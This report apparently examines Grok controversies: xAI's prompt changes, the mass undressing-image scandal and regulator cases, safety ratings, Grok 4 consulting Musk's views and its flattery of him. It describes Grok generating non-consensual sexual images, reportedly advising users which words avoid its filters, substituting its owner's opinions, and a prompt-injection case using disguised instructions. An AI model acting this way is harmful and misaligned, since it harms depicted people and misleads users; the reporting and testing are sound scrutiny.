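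TheZvi went further and wrote that three times "is enemy action". It looks as though people at xAI were deliberately steering Grok and doing it badly. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in all directions, but these had a political slant. The February change protected Musk and Trump, the May change promoted a subject Musk often posts about, and the July list contained instructions that someone had once written to make Grok less polite about politics. Nothing in the record shows, however, that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

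The July posts also affected the next model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI responded with the instruction mentioned earlier, which tells Grok to represent the identity it already knows. In the same round of fixes, xAI told Grok 4 to stop basing its opinions on Musk's.

### What Reddit users argued

The documented discussion on Reddit took place on r/singularity, a forum about advanced AI. According to Know Your Meme, some users there suggested on 8 July that people were hiding instructions in their posts. Text can include characters that readers don't see but a model still processes, so an innocent-looking question may contain an instruction to say something vile.

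This was a reasonable suspicion. In February, Willison had described how the X user Fabian Stelzer posted a made-up word with disguised instructions, and anyone who then used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku advertising an AI product. TheZvi also warned that any screenshot from July might leave out some of what Grok had received. But as Know Your Meme notes, hidden instructions could explain individual screenshots, but not why Grok was misbehaving in many threads at once. If xAI's account is right, the r/singularity users had correctly guessed that other people's posts were steering Grok, but ordinary visible text was enough to do it.

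No r/grok thread about the May or July incidents is available to cite. The nearest evidence comes from posts written in the months after Grok 3's release, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues print in reworded form. One complains that "Musk and xAI are trying to censor Grok 3", and another calls Grok's censorship a "big disappointment from Elon". Most Reddit posts about Grok in their data come from r/grok, so these may well too. They could be reactions to the February prompt, but they are undated, and many people were complaining about Grok's ordinary content filters at the time.

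## Safety practices and Musk's influence, from outside tests and insider accounts

The most serious failure of xAI's safeguards came around New Year 2026 and involved Grok's image editing. By May 2025, X users had discovered that they could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the @grok account would post the altered picture in the same thread. In late 2025, X built Grok's editing tools into the network, and by the end of December these requests had become a craze. Most of the targets were women and girls. Some users asked for sexual poses, others for blood and bruises, and some of the people in the pictures were children.

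"Undressing" apps had existed for years, but users had to find one, upload a photo and share the result somewhere. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were in one place, and the victim could find the picture under her own post.

### How many images

Those who tried to measure the abuse as it happened included Reuters, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X sued unsuccessfully over earlier research.

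| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Public requests over ten minutes on 2 January | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | @grok's images over 24 hours on 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images @grok posted in 11 days | 65% sexualised, including 101 images that seemed to show children |

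CCDH scaled up its sample to reach its well-known totals of about 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 that appeared to show children. The first total has little sampling error, but the second is based on only 101 pictures, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definitions behind CCDH's estimate matter more than its sampling. CCDH counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it didn't have the original photos or the requests, so it couldn't tell how many pictures were edits of real people who hadn't agreed to them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the sample supports. The New York Times more cautiously estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women from one account in nine days.

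None of these counts includes items made on the private app and website. AI Forensics recovered about 800 of those items, and almost 10% appeared to show very young people in photorealistic sexual scenes. That percentage can't be applied to everything the app produced, because it covers only what the researchers could recover. But it suggests that the public pictures weren't the worst.

### What xAI changed

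On 9 January xAI stopped the @grok account from making pictures for non-paying users. Anyone could still make them with the edit button on X or in the app. The restriction has some merit, since paying users leave card details that police can trace. But Virginia's attorney general, who is now suing, says the change let the company profit from the images without stopping them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

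On 14 January xAI announced limits on editing pictures of real people, and said it would block images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month, a drop that could be due to chance. The reporters had often told Grok that the person in the photo did not consent. Rival chatbots refused the same kinds of request.

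Later filters seem to have helped, but in June WIRED still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of an American elected official. Guides to getting round the filters were also circulating openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises the investigation). Virginia's investigators allege that, in their tests, Grok's filters were inconsistent and the chatbot advised users which words to avoid so as not to trigger them.

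### Where the cases stand

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image tools had broken the country's privacy law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. The larger European and American cases are still open.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept investigating. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom decided in February that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction, which left X as the only target. Ofcom's staff then planned to audit X and Grok using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled.

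Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, records that the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts that hadn't proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom noted that the fault wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom hasn't issued a provisional or final finding against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

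In January, the European Commission began its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An argument X might make, that Grok is a separate service, is hard to accept because Grok has an account that posts on X, and X put a Grok button on the pictures it hosts. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December.

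The French investigation began before the scandal, with allegations about X's algorithms, and prosecutors widened it to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Musk didn't appear when they summoned him on 20 April. In May they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August, Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who leads the cybercrime section, was still calling for this in a forthcoming book.

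On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue. Both rely on consumer protection law and argue that the company misled people about its safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total will depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation. A court order could matter more than the money if it specifies what Grok must refuse.

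More than a dozen individuals are also suing. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that the plaintiff in one proposed class action alleges xAI reused as training material abusive pictures that Grok had made. No court has ruled on that claim.

### The case for xAI

xAI's main defence is that the users are to blame. X's safety team wrote on 23 November that people who made such material broke the terms of service while "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company has acted on this view. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, a case that Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes as the first of its kind. It has since sued at least one more person.

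At the height of the scandal, ordinary requests such as "put her in a bikini" worked in public thousands of times an hour, without any attempt to get around the filters. Some users probably did work hard to beat the filters, and everyone who typed these requests is certainly responsible. But a court can hold both the users and the company responsible, so blaming users doesn't settle whether the company did enough.

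Musk defends Grok's permissiveness as a deliberate choice, and his argument is better than his critics usually allow. On 14 January he wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films. Adults may lawfully read and watch such things, and a chatbot that lectures a novelist about a kidnapping plot is a worse product. The rule also rightly separates invented people from real ones, but Grok didn't follow it.

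He also accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship" after the prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X. A ban would silence a great deal of lawful speech to stop one feature, which is a reason to prefer narrower remedies but not much of a reason to leave the feature alone. Most of what regulators have asked for concerns pictures of children and of people who never consented, which few defenders of free speech would want to protect.

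Musk was less convincing when he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Many of the public pictures showed children in bikinis or transparent clothes, so his denial didn't cover much of what people were complaining about. In Britain, where the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised pictures of her, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content can't breach anyone's right to privacy. If the court agrees, someone humiliated by a picture that everyone knows is fake could have no privacy claim.

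### Why a filter can block too much and too little

Many of Grok's subscribers have the opposite complaint, that it refuses harmless requests. Both complaints can be true. Most of these pictures are abusive because the people in them didn't consent, which a filter can't detect. It has to rely on clues such as the words in the request or the amount of skin in the image. For example, a filter that blocks the word "nude" will reject a request for nude lipstick but allow one for a dress made of cling film.

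Persistence makes this worse. If a filter catches nine out of ten attempts at an abusive picture, and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten versions has a 65% chance of success, because the chance that all ten are blocked is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns which wording works will do better. A subscriber with a harmless request, such as tidying up a holiday photo, will give up after two tries and complain on Reddit.

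Grok's restrictions also vary by where people use it, which leaves another gap. When xAI restricted the @grok account in January, the edit button and the app still worked, so users who were refused in one place could go to another. Tightening the strictest filter while leaving a looser one elsewhere will annoy customers and stop fairly little abuse. Better safeguards would check whether a photo shows a real person, apply the same rule everywhere and suspend accounts that repeatedly try to break it.

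### Tests and ratings of xAI's safety work

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, published an assessment of Grok in January 2026. Between November and 22 January, its testers used accounts set up as teenagers on the app, the website and X. They tested text, voice, pictures and video, and settings such as Kids Mode and a conspiracy mode. Grok didn't verify ages and missed obvious clues that a user was a teenager. Kids Mode often failed to stop sexual or violent material. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old complained about an English teacher, Grok in conspiracy mode replied that Shakespeare was code for the Illuminati.

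Robbie Torney, who led the assessment, called Grok "among the worst we've seen". The testers were looking for failures, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary teenager would encounter one. The Shakespeare reply is mostly silly, but the failure of Kids Mode is more serious because xAI offered the mode to parents as protection.

xAI's own safety document is mainly about larger dangers. The version of its Risk Management Framework from August 2025 deals with help for people building biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and with loss of control over AI. It sets two numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

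It is good that xAI published numerical limits, because outsiders can at least dispute them. The first limit is again weak against repeated attempts, since at a rate of one in twenty, someone who made fourteen independent tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The second is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. Neither limit covers undressing a stranger in a photo, so xAI could have met both throughout the scandal.

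The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave xAI a D in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. That put xAI near the bottom, below Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got a C+, and Google DeepMind, which got a C. Eight outside experts graded the companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. No company did well overall, and none scored higher than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The experts graded xAI before the worst of the image abuse.

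Low staffing helps explain the grade. xAI's team for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites. X had its own safety staff also working on the problem, but xAI's team was still very small for a company that was adding an adult video generator to a social network.

### What former employees say about Musk

The Washington Post's February 2026 article draws on interviews with more than six former employees of X and xAI. They said Musk wanted Grok to be more popular and pressed staff on "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend in conversation with it. They also said xAI loosened its limits on sexual material and managers disregarded warnings about where this could lead.

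Someone who gets a tax question answered in thirty seconds and leaves adds thirty user active seconds to Grok's total, while someone who flirts with one of its animated companions for twenty minutes adds 1,200. Staff judged by that measure have an incentive to build a sexual product even if nobody orders them to.

These accounts come from several former employees, and the products xAI released in 2025 fit what they describe. The former employees may have grievances, and some may want to distance themselves from the scandal. Even so, their accounts are the best evidence of Musk's influence on Grok as a business. They don't show that he dictated particular answers about politics or himself.

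An owner's views can reach those answers in three ways. Somebody can put an instruction in the system prompt, such as the February 2025 line protecting Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. The company can choose training material and rewards that favour certain answers. Or the model can infer who owns it and guess what he would want, without anyone asking it to.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

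In July 2025, users asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Simon Willison repeated the test, saw the search in Grok's displayed steps and got the answer "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard also tried it and found that 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited were about Musk.

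Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Grok's response to a small change in wording supports this. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a longer comparison and didn't search for Musk.

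xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. The instruction xAI added to stop this also told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or of earlier versions of Grok.

A hidden instruction may have caused the searches, but the change of wording makes that less likely, because an instruction to follow Musk on the Middle East should have applied to both questions. Training presumably played some part by giving Grok the habit of substituting its owner's opinion for its own. This may not have been intentional, but the result was the same for users who wanted a neutral answer.

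### The flattery of November 2025

Around 20 November 2025, the @grok account began posting extravagant praise of Musk. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, ranked him among the greatest minds in history and favoured him to beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Users then got it to say he was better at drinking urine than any other human. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", and many of the replies disappeared.

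Some of the questions were plainly traps, but asking whether Musk or LeBron James is fitter is hardly one. A chatbot that can be manipulated should also be easy to push towards insults. The urine answer suggests a crude tendency to put Musk first in any comparison, and it is hard to believe that anyone at xAI wanted that result.

The Verge found that the private chatbot rated James's physique as better, so the cause was more likely something specific to the public account, such as its instructions or the posts it was reading, than a general lesson from training. The published prompt contained no order to praise Musk, but xAI had run the account on unpublished text that July, so an unpublished instruction is still possible. Of the three explanations, direct instruction and a guess about the owner both fit, and there isn't enough public evidence to choose between them.

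### Tests of political slant

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People saw most of the models as leaning left, and xAI's had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left, after OpenAI's. Musk's politics evidently hadn't passed straight into Grok or outweighed what xAI's models had learned from ordinary text. The study measured how readers perceived the answers, which is relevant to a consumer product, but not whether the answers were accurate.

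In July 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, asked Grok 4 and three rivals how far they agreed with 2,500 political statements. Grok was left of centre but to the right of most of its rivals. It took extreme positions more often than they did, on both the left and the right. It was also harsher on Musk's companies, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule to please him.

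Anthropic ran a different test that November. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguing for and against the same policy, and had a model grade whether the two answers were equally helpful. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic has little reason to flatter a competitor, so the result deserves some weight. But a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still give a slanted answer when asked for its opinion.

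New York Times reporters found that Grok shifted to the right when they changed its system prompt, which is the best evidence for direct instruction. The other tests compare finished models and can't separate the effects of training from those of a prompt. All of them predate Grok 4.5, and the Promptfoo and Anthropic tests didn't use the @grok account, where the political arguments happen.
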